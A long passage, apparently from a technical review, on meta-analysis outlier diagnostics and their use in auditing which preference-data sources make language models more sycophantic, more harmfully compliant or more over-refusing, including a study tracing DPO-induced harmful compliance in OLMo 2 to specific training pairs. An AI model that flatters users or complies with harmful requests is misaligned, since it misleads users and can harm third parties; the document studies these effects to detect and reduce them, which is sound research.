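They fit this model for each study in turn and use a likelihood ratio to measure how much better it fits the data than the ordinary model. The final, joint model keeps the extra variance for each study where the improvement is large enough.

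In ten trials of the drug CDP-choline for memory problems, trial 8 had a likelihood ratio about three times the threshold. Its extra variance was so large that it lost nearly all its weight, which lowered the estimated benefit from 0.40 to 0.19 standard deviations and $\hat\tau^2$ from 0.19 to zero. In 70 trials of fluoride toothpaste, the method flagged three outliers, but the estimated effect changed only from −0.30 to −0.28. ISIS-4 had the highest likelihood ratio of the magnesium trials but did not reach the threshold, because a random-effects model already allows for differences between trials. The first stage tests one study at a time, so it could still miss a cluster of similar outliers.

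A mixture model considers all studies at once. It assumes that a fraction $\pi$ of them come from an outlying group with the same mean but a larger heterogeneity variance, $\tau_o^2$:

$$y_i \sim (1-\pi)\,N(\mu,\, v_i+\tau^2) + \pi\, N(\mu,\, v_i+\tau_o^2).$$

The fitted model estimates each study's probability of belonging to the outlying group, and analysts commonly flag studies with a probability above 0.9. The fitting algorithm can converge on a poor solution, so the standard software runs it from 20 starting points.

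Mixture models can fail too. In *A novel robust meta-analysis model using the t distribution*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) added an eleventh trial to the CDP-choline data and reduced the sampling variance of trial 8. The mixture model then missed the new trial, although its result was the most extreme. Two other robust models flagged the new trial but no longer flagged trial 8. Wang and colleagues' proposed model, which replaces the normal distribution with a heavier-tailed t distribution, flagged both. But they designed this test themselves, and it uses a single altered dataset.

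### Deleting whole clusters

Sometimes the analyst knows in advance which results may be wrong together, for example because they come from the same study or the same laboratory. Deleting a single estimate then leaves the others from that group in place, so it makes sense to delete the whole group.

In *Outlier and influence cases 3-level meta-analysis*, Viechtbauer demonstrates this on a dataset of schools grouped into districts. Cook's distances for single estimates suggest that perhaps two are somewhat influential. When he calculates the distances by district, one district is influential, probably the one with those two estimates. The same choice arises for GOSH plots, where a subset can be a set of estimates or a set of studies, as the mailing-list exchange *GOSH plots for multi-level meta (rma.mv)* notes. Cluster deletion needs only one refit per cluster, but it cannot find outliers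 that are similar for a reason the analyst has not recorded.

The table compares approximate numbers of model fits, assuming 100 candidate cores for the forward search and 5,000 simulated datasets for the variance shift thresholds.

| Method | 10 studies | 20 studies | 50 studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete one study | 10 | 20 | 50 |
| Delete every group of three | 120 | 1,140 | 19,600 |
| GOSH, all subsets | 1,023 | 1,048,575 | $10^{15}$ |
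| Forward search | 108 | 116 | 140 |
| Variance shift with simulated thresholds | 55,000 | 105,000 | 255,000 |
| Mixture model, 20 starts | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Most of these numbers are manageable because a refit reuses published results and usually takes a fraction of a second. Petropoulou and colleagues' forward searches took 27 seconds for the 24 smoking trials and 59 seconds for the 35 skin trials.

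### Thresholds from simulation

A parametric bootstrap can replace the fixed cut-offs and provide cut-offs for diagnostics that have none, such as the covariance ratio. The analyst fits the ordinary random-effects model and uses it to simulate thousands of datasets with the same number of studies and the same sampling variances. These datasets contain no outliers, so their diagnostics show how extreme ordinary studies can look by chance.

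Gumedze and Jackson record the three largest likelihood ratios in each simulated dataset. The 95th percentile of the largest ratios is a threshold that the most extreme of $k$ ordinary studies would exceed in only 5% of meta-analyses. The corresponding thresholds for the second- and third-largest ratios help to judge whether there are two or three outliers.

In *Outlier detection and influence diagnostics in network meta-analysis* (2019), Noma, Gosho and colleagues instead simulate a separate threshold for each comparison, without correcting for the number of comparisons. They flagged three of 28 residuals in blood-pressure trials and argue that this is more than chance would produce. However, if the comparisons were independent, three or more would fall outside their 95% limits by chance about 16% of the time.

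Neither version prevents masking, because the simulation starts from a model fitted to all the studies. A hidden cluster inflates $\hat\tau^2$ in that model, so the simulated studies are as spread out as the real ones.

### Studies with several outcomes

A study can be ordinary on each outcome and still report an odd combination. Suppose two outcomes usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.8, and a study is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean on one and 1.5 below on the other. Neither residual stands out on its own. A multivariate residual combines them:

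$$d_i^2 = (\mathbf{y}_i-\hat{\mathbf{y}}_{i(i)})^{\top}\,\mathbf{V}_i^{-1}\,(\mathbf{y}_i-\hat{\mathbf{y}}_{i(i)}),$$

where $\mathbf{y}_i$ lists the study's outcomes, $\hat{\mathbf{y}}_{i(i)}$ lists the predictions from the other studies, and $\mathbf{V}_i$ contains the variances and covariances of the differences. For this study, $d_i^2$ is 22.5, far above the 95% threshold of 6.0 for two outcomes. If both results were 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, it would be only 2.5.

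*Bayesian influence diagnostics and outlier detection for meta-analysis of diagnostic test accuracy* (Matsushima, Noma and colleagues, 2019) uses a residual of this kind for medical tests, where sensitivity and the false-positive rate are correlated. But a large $d_i^2$ does not show which outcome is responsible, so analysts should also look at the separate residuals.

### Fabricated studies

One of the three blood-pressure trials that Noma and colleagues flagged was the Jikei Heart Study, which *The Lancet* had retracted because of falsified data. It reported heart failure in 19 of 1,541 patients on one type of drug and in 36 of 1,540 on conventional treatment, and its residual was 2.24. TRANSCEND, which was not falsified, had a residual of −2.53, larger in absolute value, perhaps because patients in its placebo group took more of other blood-pressure drugs. The third trial, HYVET, had stopped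 early, which tends to exaggerate effects. So the diagnostics flagged the falsified trial but did not show which of the three it was.

Reviewers who check only for outliers would miss a falsified trial whose result is close to the average. Such a trial has almost no residual and barely moves the pooled mean, but it makes the evidence look stronger than it is. To detect it, reviewers need to examine the trial's underlying data.

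The GRIM test, by Nick Brown and James Heathers, checks whether a reported mean is arithmetically possible. If 19 people answer a question in whole numbers, their total is also a whole number. A total of 66 gives a mean of 3.47 and a total of 67 gives 3.53, so a reported mean of 3.48 is impossible. With means rounded to two decimals, the test works only for samples of fewer than 100 people. About half of the 71 psychology articles that Brown and Heathers could test had at least one impossible mean. That is too many for fraud to be the likely explanation in every case, and typing errors or missing answers can explain some of them.

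The anaesthetist John Carlisle looks for fabricated trials by comparing the groups' characteristics before treatment. If researchers assigned patients at random, the p-values for differences in characteristics such as age and weight should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. Ten independent p-values would all exceed 0.8 in about one in ten million trials, so this pattern would suggest that someone invented the data and made the groups too similar. But real characteristics are often correlated, which makes such patterns more common than this calculation implies. In 2017 Carlisle applied the method to 5,087 trials, including PREDIMED, a famous trial of the Mediterranean diet. This led PREDIMED's investigators to find that some participants had not been individually randomized. The problem was real but was not fabrication, and they retracted the paper and published a corrected analysis.

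INSPECT-SR, a tool for systematic reviewers, combines many such checks. Reviewers look for retractions and other notices, assess whether the trial's registration, ethics approval and recruitment are plausible, and search for copied text or figures and for impossible results. They then judge how serious the concerns are. Excluding a trial on these grounds is easier to defend than excluding it for an unusual effect, because the decision does not depend on which result the reviewer wants.

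### How often outlier rules change conclusions

Havranek, Irsova and colleagues (2026), in *Do decisions about outliers and influential effects matter?*, measured how much the handling of outliers changes the results of meta-analyses. They applied four rules for handling outliers to 358 meta-analyses from psychology, psychotherapy and exercise research, each with at least ten estimates. They publicly committed to the rules and analysis code before seeing any results. They compared the result under each rule with the result when no rule was applied, using both a random-effects model and a second method that weights estimates by $1/v_i$. Effects are in standard deviations, and the typical pooled effect was 0.40.

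| Rule | Median change in the pooled effect | Changes statistical significance | Moves the effect across 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the largest effect | 0.024 | 3.4% | 5.9% |
| Delete residuals beyond ±3 | 0.006 | 2.8% | 5.7% |
| Pull the top and bottom 5% of effects inwards (winsorizing) | 0.006 | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| Delete DFBETAS beyond $\pm 2/\sqrt{k}$ | 0.045 | 5.5% | 7.1% |

The pooled effect usually hardly changes. But in 11.5% of the meta-analyses, at least one rule changed statistical significance under at least one method, and in 15.9%, at least one moved the effect across 0.20, the threshold for an effect large enough to matter. Almost all of these results were already close to the threshold. Changes were more common in small meta-analyses.

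Havranek and colleagues recommend the DFBETAS rule as a first check because it is the most sensitive, but part of that sensitivity comes from its lower cut-off. With equal weights and a fixed $\tau^2$, DFBETAS equals $t_i/\sqrt{k-1}$, so the rule deletes studies with residuals beyond about ±2, while the residual rule uses ±3. The DFBETAS rule would delete about 5% of the estimates even if nothing were wrong with them.

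None of the four rules tests for clusters, so the study may understate how much masked outliers matter. The psychology data, which make up most of the sample, do not include which estimates come from the same study.

### Whether to delete, downweight or only investigate

The rates above don't show which rule gives the right answer, and Havranek and colleagues disagree among themselves. One of them prefers winsorizing, which changes the fewest conclusions. But in all 17 cases where it changed significance, it turned a non-significant result into a significant one. Winsorizing can also hide a moderator that explains the unusual results.

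They do agree that the analyst should investigate first. If the flagged estimate is a transcription error, the analyst should correct it and keep the study. If a moderator explains the estimate, the analyst should include that moderator in the model. If they find no explanation, they would omit the estimate and report the results both with and without it, having decided beforehand which result is the main one. Gumedze and Jackson prefer to downweight unexplained outliers in a secondary analysis, because deleting trials for their findings introduces bias.

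Choosing between downweighting and excluding a study hardly matters for extreme outliers, since downweighting removed almost all of the CDP-choline trial's weight. Downweighting seems better for milder outliers, because a study just past a cut-off keeps some influence. Fabricated data should get no weight, but no downweighting method would reduce the weight of a fabricated study that fits the other results.

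Downweighting also assumes that the majority is right. That is true by construction when three studies out of eleven are faulty, but in the magnesium trials, ISIS-4 disagreed with fifteen smaller trials and was by far the largest. Deleting it for that disagreement would have removed the best evidence that magnesium does not save lives.

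## How can these diagnostics be applied to preference datasets?

The closest published applications of these diagnostics are in areas of machine learning other than preference data. Davis (2026), in *Bayesian Complete-Pooling in Cross-Subject Classification for Motor Imagery Electroencephalogram*, compared Bayesian classifiers with ordinary ones on 20 public datasets of brain recordings. Davis then pooled the differences in a random-effects model, treating each dataset as a study, and repeated the analysis leaving out one dataset at a time. Leaving out a dataset that Davis could use only in part changed no conclusion, but leaving out all the datasets where checks had flagged problems with the Bayesian fitting removed both statistically significant effects. However, each dataset was a separate experiment, and none was used to train a shared model.

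*Influence Diagnostics in High-dimensional M-estimation* (2026) borrows the name DFBETA for the distance a linear model's parameters move when a single training example is deleted. An auditor of preference data needs to measure the effect of whole sources on a language model, so they would have to combine existing techniques, some of which fit this task better than others.

### From studies to sources

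| Meta-analysis | Audit of a mixture |
|---|---|
| Study | Source, under a definition chosen in advance |
| Observed effect $y_i$ | Measured source effect, in percentage points |
| Sampling variance $v_i$ | Uncertainty from the choice of evaluation prompts and from training seeds |
| Heterogeneity $\tau^2$ | How much the true source effects differ |
| Moderator | A property of the source, such as which models wrote the responses |
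| Cluster | Sources with common prompts or response models |
| Pooled mean $\hat\mu$ | The effect of an average source |

A training seed is a number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the order of the examples.

The two columns differ most in how the pooled mean is used. In medicine, it is the answer people want. Auditors rarely need to know the average effect of a source, and use the mean mainly as a baseline for judging whether one source is unusual. The studentized deleted residual therefore carries over well, because it compares one source with the others. Cook's distance and DFFITS are poorly suited to audits because they measure a source's influence on the average source effect, not on the model. To find the influence on the model, the auditor has to retrain without the source or estimate the result of doing so. The residual then helps to judge whether the largest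 measured change is larger than noise and ordinary variation would explain.

An audit could also test for moderators, which are variables that explain why an effect differs between studies. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Same Signal, Different Semantics*, treated 126 coding agents as separate studies, where each agent combined a language model with a software framework. Runs with fewer errors solved more tasks in 47 agents and fewer tasks in 48, so a pooled mean would have hidden both patterns. For another signal, run length, the framework explained 64% of the variation between agents and the language model explained 10%. An auditor of Dolci could compare the response-generating recipe and the prompt dataset in the same way, but would need to measure each combination of the two separately.

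### Four ways to measure a source effect

Let $f(M)$ be the rate of a behaviour after tuning on the set of sources $M$. Then $f(\varnothing)$ is the SFT checkpoint's rate, and $f(N)$ is the rate after tuning on the full mixture $N$.

- Tuning on one source alone estimates $f(\{i\})-f(\varnothing)$, the effect of source $i$ without the others.
- Leave-one-source-out estimates $f(N)-f(N\setminus\{i\})$, what source $i$ adds to the mixture that the developer actually used.
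- Subset regression trains on many random sets of sources and fits $f(M)\approx\alpha+\sum_i\beta_i z_i$, where $z_i$ is 1 if $M$ contains source $i$ and 0 otherwise. The coefficient $\beta_i$ is roughly the source's average effect across these mixtures.
- Merging tunes one model per source and averages their weights. The merged model stands in for a model tuned on the mixture, so it can approximate any of the other designs.

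The designs agree only if sources act independently. The table shows invented effects of two sources, A and B, in percentage points. The regression uses all four subsets of A and B, including the empty one.

| How A and B combine | Both together | Each alone (A, B) | Leave-one-source-out (A, B) | Subset regression (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20 | 10, 10 | 10, 10 | 10, 10 |
| Redundant | 10 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 | 5, 5 |
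| Effective only together | 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 5, 5 |
| B cancels A | 0 | 10, 0 | 0, −10 | 5, −5 |

Leave-one-source-out fits the definition of dominance best, since it changes one source and holds the rest fixed. But it would miss two redundant sources, because either one can cause the whole problem when the other is removed. Regression gives redundant sources the same coefficients as sources that work only together, unless the auditor adds a product term $z_A z_B$. Its coefficient is −10 if the sources are redundant and +10 if they work only together. In the last row, B could be a safety dataset that offsets a permissive one. Leave-one-source-out shows what B prevents, but not that the developer needs B because of A.

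In a real mixture, a source's estimated effect can even change sign depending on whether one trains on the source alone or leaves it out. Blank and colleagues measured sycophantic agreement of 12% in the Olmo 3 SFT checkpoint and 32% after DPO on all of Dolci. DPO on the delta-learning pairs alone gave 35%, while the GPT-judged pairs alone produced less than half of the full mixture's increase. Each group on its own therefore makes the model more sycophantic. But if one ignores the 10,000 multi-turn pairs, the run on delta-learning pairs alone is also the run that leaves out the judged pairs, and its rate was 3 points higher than the full mixture's. By leave-one-source-out, then, the judged pairs make the model slightly less sycophantic, possibly by diluting the delta-learning pairs, which have a stronger effect. The 3-point difference may be within seed noise, however.

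Data within a single source can also be redundant. About 75,000 of the 125,000 delta-learning pairs, chosen at random, were enough to reach the full mixture's level of sycophancy. If an auditor split the 125,000 pairs into ten sources and removed them one at a time, each removal would probably have almost no effect.

### What regression over subsets can identify

Siboni and Rostami (2026) provide a careful example of subset regression in *A helps B while B hurts A*, although they used SFT and measured accuracy, not safety. They generated eight types of task from a collection of neuroscience papers and tuned each of two models on 94 mixtures of these types. Every mixture had 6,000 examples, split equally between its task types, and left out the types used for testing.

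The additive regression explained 77% of the variation in accuracy on unseen mixtures for Qwen3-32B and 75% for a Mistral model. Adding all pairwise interactions raised these figures to 84% and 85%. On a second, smaller corpus, the additive model explained 56%, and adding interactions lowered this to 52%. So the sources interacted, but adding up their effects was a fair approximation. It is unknown whether source effects on refusals or sycophancy are as additive.

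The regression also identified a dominant source, critiques of research methods. Qwen3-32B answered 20% of the multi-hop questions correctly before tuning and 22% after tuning on all seven other task types. When the critiques and two other types were left out, it reached 34%, and most of the predicted gain came from dropping the critiques. Siboni and Rostami recorded their predictions before they trained the test models. Over eight comparisons, the predictions were off by 2.3 points on average, compared with 6.2 for a forecast of no change. Random selections of 24 runs gave nearly as much improvement as the full set. *A tour of data, eval, and scaling language models with Olmo* (Heineman, 2026) reports that, for pretraining data, the number of runs needed grows linearly with the number of sources, so a mixture with twenty sources needs more.

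A fixed budget limits what such a regression can identify. If each source adds 2 points to the harmful-response rate, the predicted rate for every mixture is the same as if no source had an effect of its own but each increase of one in the number of sources added 2 points. No amount of data can distinguish these two cases. One can add any constant $c$ to all the $\beta_i$ and subtract it from the coefficient for the number of sources without changing any prediction, so only differences between sources are identifiable. The studentized deleted residual depends only on these differences and is unaffected, but the pooled mean can no longer be interpreted as an average source effect.

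With a fixed budget, the amount of data from each source also depends on how many sources are in the mixture. If the budget is 6,000 pairs, a mixture of two sources has 3,000 from each and a mixture of six has 1,000 from each. A source's coefficient therefore reflects both the kind of data it contains and how much of that data the model was trained on. An auditor could hold the number of pairs per source fixed, but then the total would vary.

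### Merging as a substitute for retraining

With merging, six tuned models are enough to approximate all 63 combinations of six sources. According to *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026), this works only if tuning changes the weights so little that the changes from separate sources approximately add up. *MergeMix* (2026) argues that merging may be a steadier guide than retraining, because its results vary smoothly with the proportions while those of real training fluctuate. But smooth results can still be wrong, especially if averaging hides real interactions between sources.

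The evidence so far is mostly about capabilities. *Merge to Mix* (Tao, Vinken et al., 2025) compared the scores of merged models with those of models trained on the corresponding mixtures and found an average correlation of 0.78 for image classification and 0.57 for language tasks. At 0.57, the merged models' scores account for about a third of the variation in the trained models' scores. That may be enough to find a good mixture, but it is weak evidence against a particular source.

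Na, Magnusson and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Data Ablation Approximations for Language Models through Modular Training and Merging*, found strong correlations for perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But they did not check comparisons between mixtures with different numbers of parts, which leave-one-source-out audits require. They also found it easier to identify the best mixtures than the worst, but auditors are usually looking for the worst.

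For refusals, the result depends on how the models are merged. In *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) ran DPO on five groups of preference datasets, separately and mixed, then merged the separately trained models in a dozen ways. On OR-Bench, where a higher score means less over-refusal, Llama 3 scored 35 with their basic mixture and between 28 and 70 with merging. Simple averaging of the weights gave 41. On a Mistral model, simple averaging and the mixture both scored 73. Yang and colleagues wanted to build better models, not to predict what a mixture does, and several of their merging methods deliberately remove conflicts between datasets. An auditor should therefore use simple averaging and confirm any important finding by retraining.

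Training a smaller model is another substitute. Siboni and Rostami repeated their regression on four smaller Qwen3 models, and the source effects correlated with those for the largest model at 0.76 to 0.92.

### Standard errors and seed noise

A source effect is a difference between two models' rates, and it has two kinds of error. Other evaluation prompts would have given a somewhat different result, and so would other training seeds. If the auditor tests both models on the same $n$ prompts and trains each one $S$ times, the variance is roughly

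$$v_i \approx \frac{s_d^2}{n} + \frac{2\sigma^2}{S}.$$

Here $s_d^2$ is the variance, across prompts, of the difference between the two models' results, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rate across seeds. Suppose the models give different verdicts on 6% of the prompts. With 600 prompts, the first term alone gives a standard error of 1 percentage point. If $\sigma$ is 0.6 points and the auditor trains each model once, the total standard error is 1.3 points. Using 10,000 prompts would reduce it only to 0.9 points, because more prompts don't reduce seed noise.

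The prompts must also be independent. Blank and colleagues' sycophancy test combines 1,000 questions with 11 objections to make 11,000 exchanges. A model that is unsure of one answer may abandon it under most of the objections, so the auditor should calculate the error from the variation between questions.

The value of 0.6 is realistic for at least one case. In *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), a model refused fewer harmful requests after DPO on human preferences from Chatbot Arena. Over three seeds, refusal fell by 15.5 points on the unsafe XSTest prompts and 10.2 points on BeaverTails, each with a standard deviation of 0.6. Three runs are too few to estimate the standard deviation precisely, and the true value could plausibly be half as large or six times as large.

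Using the same seeds for both models may reduce the noise, but not reliably. The same study compared this model with one that had different data at the end of pretraining. On BeaverTails, the difference between them varied by 0.3 points between seeds, less than the 0.7 expected from unrelated runs. On XSTest, it varied by 1.3, more than the expected 1.0. Fixing the seed also doesn't make runs identical. When Siboni and Rostami trained the same mixture twice with the same seed, the scores differed by 1.7 points.

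If repeated runs are too expensive, the variation between the last few checkpoints of a single run may give a rough idea of the noise between runs. Heineman reports that the two correlate in pretraining, based on ten models with different seeds and data orders. Preference tuning is much shorter, so the correlation may not hold there.

An auditor who ignores seed noise will get too large a $\hat\tau^2$, because the extra scatter is counted as real differences between sources. The residuals are less affected, since their denominator contains the sum of $v_i$ and $\hat\tau^2$. The leave-one-source-out effects are also correlated, because they all use the same model tuned on the full mixture. If that model's harmful-response rate is 2 points too high by chance, every source effect is also 2 points too high. This error cancels when sources are compared with each other but remains in the pooled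 mean, so an auditor who treats the effects as independent will be too cautious about outliers and too confident about the mean.

### A worked example with six sources

Suppose an auditor tunes a model on each of six sources alone. They raise the harmful-response rate by 1, 2, 1, 3, 2 and 12 percentage points, each with a standard error of 1, and the errors are independent. With equal standard errors, the pooled mean is the ordinary average, 3.5. Cochran's $Q$ is 89.5, and the DerSimonian-Laird estimator, the simple one that rescales the excess of $Q$ over $k-1$, gives

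$$\hat\tau^2=\frac{Q-(k-1)}{k-1}=\frac{89.5-5}{5}=16.9.$$

The denominator takes this simple form because every $v_i$ is 1. Without the sixth source, the mean is 1.8 and $Q$ is 2.8. That is less than the 4 expected from chance alone, so $\hat\tau^2$ is 0. The sixth source's studentized deleted residual is

$$t_6=\frac{12-1.8}{\sqrt{1+0+0.2}}\approx 9.3.$$

Five sources are too few to rule out heterogeneity, and the 95% interval for $\tau^2$ runs from 0 to about 4.8. But using 4.8 in the formula would still give a residual of 3.9.

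Now add an exact copy of the sixth source, which also raises the rate by 12 points when the auditor tunes on it alone.

| | Six sources | With the copy |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled mean | 3.5 | 4.7 |
| $\hat\tau^2$ | 16.9 | 24.2 |
| Pooled mean without the suspect source | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| $\hat\tau^2$ without the suspect source | 0 | 16.9 |
| Residual of the suspect source | 9.3 | 1.86 |
| Cook's distance of the suspect source | 0.97 | 0.41 |

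With the copy in the data, the two harmful sources mask each other, so each has a residual below 1.96 and a Cook's distance below metafor's cut-off of 0.45. The remedies for masking work here. If the auditor deletes both harmful sources together, each again lies 9.3 standard errors from the rest. A forward search would start from the five ordinary sources and give the same distance when the first harmful source enters. These calculations reuse the measured effects and need no further training.

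Leave-one-source-out would be worse, because if one copy is enough to produce the full 12 points, removing the other changes nothing, and both copies have a measured effect of zero. No outlier method can then find them, so the auditor has to retrain without both. Exact copies are easy to detect by comparing the text, but real mixtures more often contain partial copies, as TuluDPO does with UltraFeedback, or different prompts with responses from the same two models.

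### A trial on published scores

Yang and colleagues' OR-Bench scores allow a small test on real data. The table shows how much the score changed from the starting model after DPO on each of their five groups. The residuals are calculated assuming equal standard errors. The exact size of these errors does not matter as long as it is small compared with the differences between groups, because the denominator then depends only on how much the other four groups vary.

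| What the annotators judged | Llama 3: change | Llama 3: residual | Mistral: change | Mistral: residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | +15.1 | 0.3 | +6.0 | 0.6 |
| Honesty | −5.0 | −1.4 | −13.9 | −2.3 |
| Harmlessness | +1.0 | −0.8 | −5.1 | −0.5 |
| Helpfulness and honesty | +12.8 | 0.1 | +2.6 | 0.2 |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness | +31.9 | 2.4 | +11.4 | 1.4 |

No group is an outlier under a t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which puts the cut-off at 3.18. This distribution is more appropriate here than the normal distribution, which is a poor approximation when the spread is estimated from four groups. The usual normal cut-off of 1.96 would make the last group an outlier on Llama 3 and the honesty group an outlier on Mistral.

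The five groups rank in the same order on both models, and the changes correlate at 0.96. With so few sources, the measured effects seem much more stable than the outlier flags, so an audit report should always include the measured effects. On Llama 3, the last group added 32 points by itself, but the basic mixture of all five groups added only 8, so the last group did not dominate the mixture.

### Many sources and three behaviours

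Six sources and three behaviours give 18 residuals. If nothing is wrong and the residuals are independent, there is a 60% chance that at least one of them exceeds 1.96. A Bonferroni correction raises the cut-off to about 3.0. If the auditor also has to estimate the spread from the other five sources, the t distribution raises the cut-off to about 6.6. The sixth source in the worked example, which raised the rate by 12 points, would still exceed that, but a source that raised it by 5 points would have a residual of only 2.9. An audit of six sources can therefore establish only large anomalies, unless the auditor has good standard errors and a reason to expect little heterogeneity.

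Lower cut-offs also miss some outliers. *Model-Agnostic Influential Outlier Detection for Mixed Effects and Multi-Level Models* (2026) tests a common rule for Cook's distance, 4 divided by the number of units, on artificial data about students in schools. The rule found all three outlying students but only three of the five outlying schools, which are similar to sources in a preference dataset. The schools it missed were probably the less extreme ones.

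It seems better to treat the first flags as candidates and retest them with new seeds, because the largest of 18 noisy estimates is probably an overestimate and fresh runs correct for that. When Siboni and Rostami tested their recorded predictions, six of eight predicted gains appeared and the other two, both small, became slight losses. The auditor should also choose the definition of a source, the main behaviour and the cut-off beforehand, because trying four definitions gives four times as many chances to flag something. Havranek and colleagues chose their outlier rules beforehand in the same way.

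The three behaviours are not independent either. A model that refuses requests is like a medical test for harmfulness. The share of harmful requests it refuses is its sensitivity, and its over-refusal rate is its false-positive rate. Matsushima and colleagues analyse these two quantities jointly for real medical tests, because making a test more cautious usually raises both. In Yang and colleagues' data, larger reductions in over-refusal likewise went with lower safety scores across the five groups, with a correlation of −0.8 on Llama 3 and −0.7 on Mistral.

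A source that makes the model refuse fewer harmful requests and more harmless ones would break this pattern, so its multivariate residual could be large. Such a source deserves attention because it makes the model worse at telling the two kinds of request apart, rather than just more or less cautious. But a joint model of three behaviours must estimate three variances and three covariances for the heterogeneity alone, and six sources supply only 18 effects. Separate analyses should probably remain the main result, with the joint residual as an additional check.

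### Where the analogy fails

In a meta-analysis, the result is a weighted mean, so the effect of deleting a study follows from its weight and its distance from the others. Training has no such formula. A source's influence on the model depends on how many pairs it supplies and on their gradients, which change as the model learns. If the auditor tests one source with ten seeds and the others with one, that source's estimate becomes more precise and gets more weight in the pooled mean, but the model does not change. The hat value therefore does not measure a source's leverage over the model. In the worked example, every source has a hat value of 1/6, whether it supplies 1% of the pairs or 60%.

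Removing one drug trial from a meta-analysis also leaves the other trials' results unchanged. Removing one data source can change the effects of the others, as it does when source B cancels source A, so the auditor would strictly have to measure all the remaining sources again. The order of the data can matter too. Siboni and Rostami found that rearranging the same examples changed accuracy when a harmful source was among them, whereas the order of studies doesn't affect a meta-analysis.

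The random-effects model also assumes that the studies are exchangeable, meaning that we have no reason to expect a larger effect from one study than from another before seeing the results. This is clearly false for a mixture that contains both a safety dataset and a coding dataset. A safety dataset that strongly reduces harmful compliance may be an outlier because it works. Moderators could account for such expected differences, but only with enough sources. *Meta-Analysis with Untrusted Data* (Kaul and Gordon, 2024) notes that an average medical meta-analysis has about 10 to 20 trials, which is usually too few to learn how effects depend on the trials' features, and the Tulu 3 mixture has even fewer parts, at seven.

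The most serious problem is that most sources may share a fault. Suppose the six effects are 12, 11, 12, 10, 11 and 1. The only nearly harmless source has a residual of −9.3, and the five harmful ones look ordinary. This could easily happen if the same pair of models wrote the responses for most sources. Robust methods do not help, because they also rely on most sources being sound.

The pooled mean is 9.5 points above the SFT checkpoint, which shows that something is wrong with the mixture as a whole, but not which shared property is responsible. Subset regression with a fixed budget would miss this because it identifies only differences between sources. An auditor who uses subset regression should also compare the tuned models with the SFT checkpoint and, if possible, with a model tuned on new responses to the same prompts.

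## Which sources have been found to change refusals and harmful compliance?

Researchers have traced harmful compliance mainly to the models that wrote the responses and to groups of preference pairs with similar content. They have less evidence about named prompt datasets, apart from experiments that tune a model on a single dataset. In one such experiment, tuning on Chatbot Arena comparisons made a model refuse fewer harmful requests. Most of the work uses Olmo models. Ai2 publishes their data and checkpoints, so researchers can change one component and compare the result with the official model.

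### Harmful requests with a formatting instruction

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) studied OLMo 2 7B, whose DPO mixture has about 378,000 pairs. It found that DPO made the model comply with some harmful requests when the user added a formatting instruction. One prompt asked for a message spreading false information about a competitor, in no more than 50 words. The SFT checkpoint refused it every time, while the DPO checkpoint complied in 95 of 100 attempts. Without the word limit, both checkpoints always refused.

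They measured the behaviour on 120 prompts of this form from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real chatbot conversations. They generated 100 responses to each and had GPT-5-mini score them for harm. Compliance rose sharply from SFT to DPO, and the effect was stronger in the 32-billion-parameter model. An auditor who tested only plain harmful requests would have missed most of the increase.

How Ai2 built the pairs may explain the behaviour. As in the Tulu 3 mixture, GPT-4o's ratings determined the chosen response. A harmful answer that respects a word limit can get credit for following instructions, which a refusal cannot. This is only a guess, but it would apply to every prompt dataset whose responses GPT-4o rated in the same way.

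### From a behaviour to the training pairs

The attribution method compares two kinds of change inside the model. Let $a(x,y)$ be the SFT checkpoint's internal activations at one layer, averaged over the tokens of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The behaviour vector $b$ describes how the DPO checkpoint's responses differ from the SFT checkpoint's on 150 prompts that show the problem. The datapoint vector $d_i$ describes how the chosen response in training pair $i$ differs from the rejected one:

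$$b=\frac{1}{150}\sum_{j=1}^{150}\big[a(x_j,y_j^{\text{DPO}})-a(x_j,y_j^{\text{SFT}})\big], \qquad d_i=a(x_i,y_{c,i})-a(x_i,y_{r,i}).$$

Each pair's score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, $b\cdot d_i/(\lVert b\rVert\,\lVert d_i\rVert)$. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point opposite ways. In the OLMo 2 mixture, the scores ran from −0.63 to 0.59. The cosine ignores the vectors' lengths, so it measures whether a pair pushes towards the behaviour but not how strongly.

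Xiao and Aranguri call the averaged vector $b$ a probe. To test it, they added it to the SFT checkpoint's activations while the model was responding. The model then complied with many more harmful requests, but only if they included a formatting instruction. The vector therefore captures something close to this specific behaviour rather than just a general willingness to comply.

In the five highest-ranked pairs, the chosen response complies with a crude or explicit request and the rejected one refuses. The reverse is true in the five lowest-ranked pairs. Not all of these requests are dangerous. One of the top five asks for a poem mocking a public figure's appearance, and one of the bottom five asks for a sarcastic critique of a children's television programme, which the chosen response refuses to write. The mixture therefore contains pairs that reward harmful compliance and pairs that reward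 over-refusal.

### Filtering pairs and swapping their labels

Repeating DPO from the SFT checkpoint without the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs (about 8% of the mixture) reduced the harmful-response rate by 63% compared with retraining on all the data. Swapping the chosen and rejected labels of those pairs instead reduced it by 78%. Swapping has a larger effect because it removes a push towards compliance and adds one towards refusal, so the 63% is the better estimate of what the pairs contributed.

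Xiao and Aranguri compared the probe with two other ways of ranking the pairs, an LLM judge and LESS. The judge, GPT-5-mini, rated how much more toxic the chosen response was than the rejected one. LESS scores a training pair by how well its gradient aligns with the gradients of examples of the behaviour. The probe gave the largest reduction when 30,000 pairs were removed, but the judge and LESS did better when only 3,000 were removed. The probe may therefore not be the best choice for someone who wants a short list of pairs to read.

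Ranking the whole mixture with the probe took about 12 hours on one H100 GPU and cost about $30. LESS took 128 hours and cost about $320, and the judge cost about $500. These figures exclude the considerable cost of building the probe. To find 150 useful prompts, the researchers started with 8,000 generated prompts and sampled 100 responses per prompt from each checkpoint, with and without the formatting instruction, which meant generating and scoring 3.2 million responses. LESS used the same 150 prompts, but the judge did not need them.

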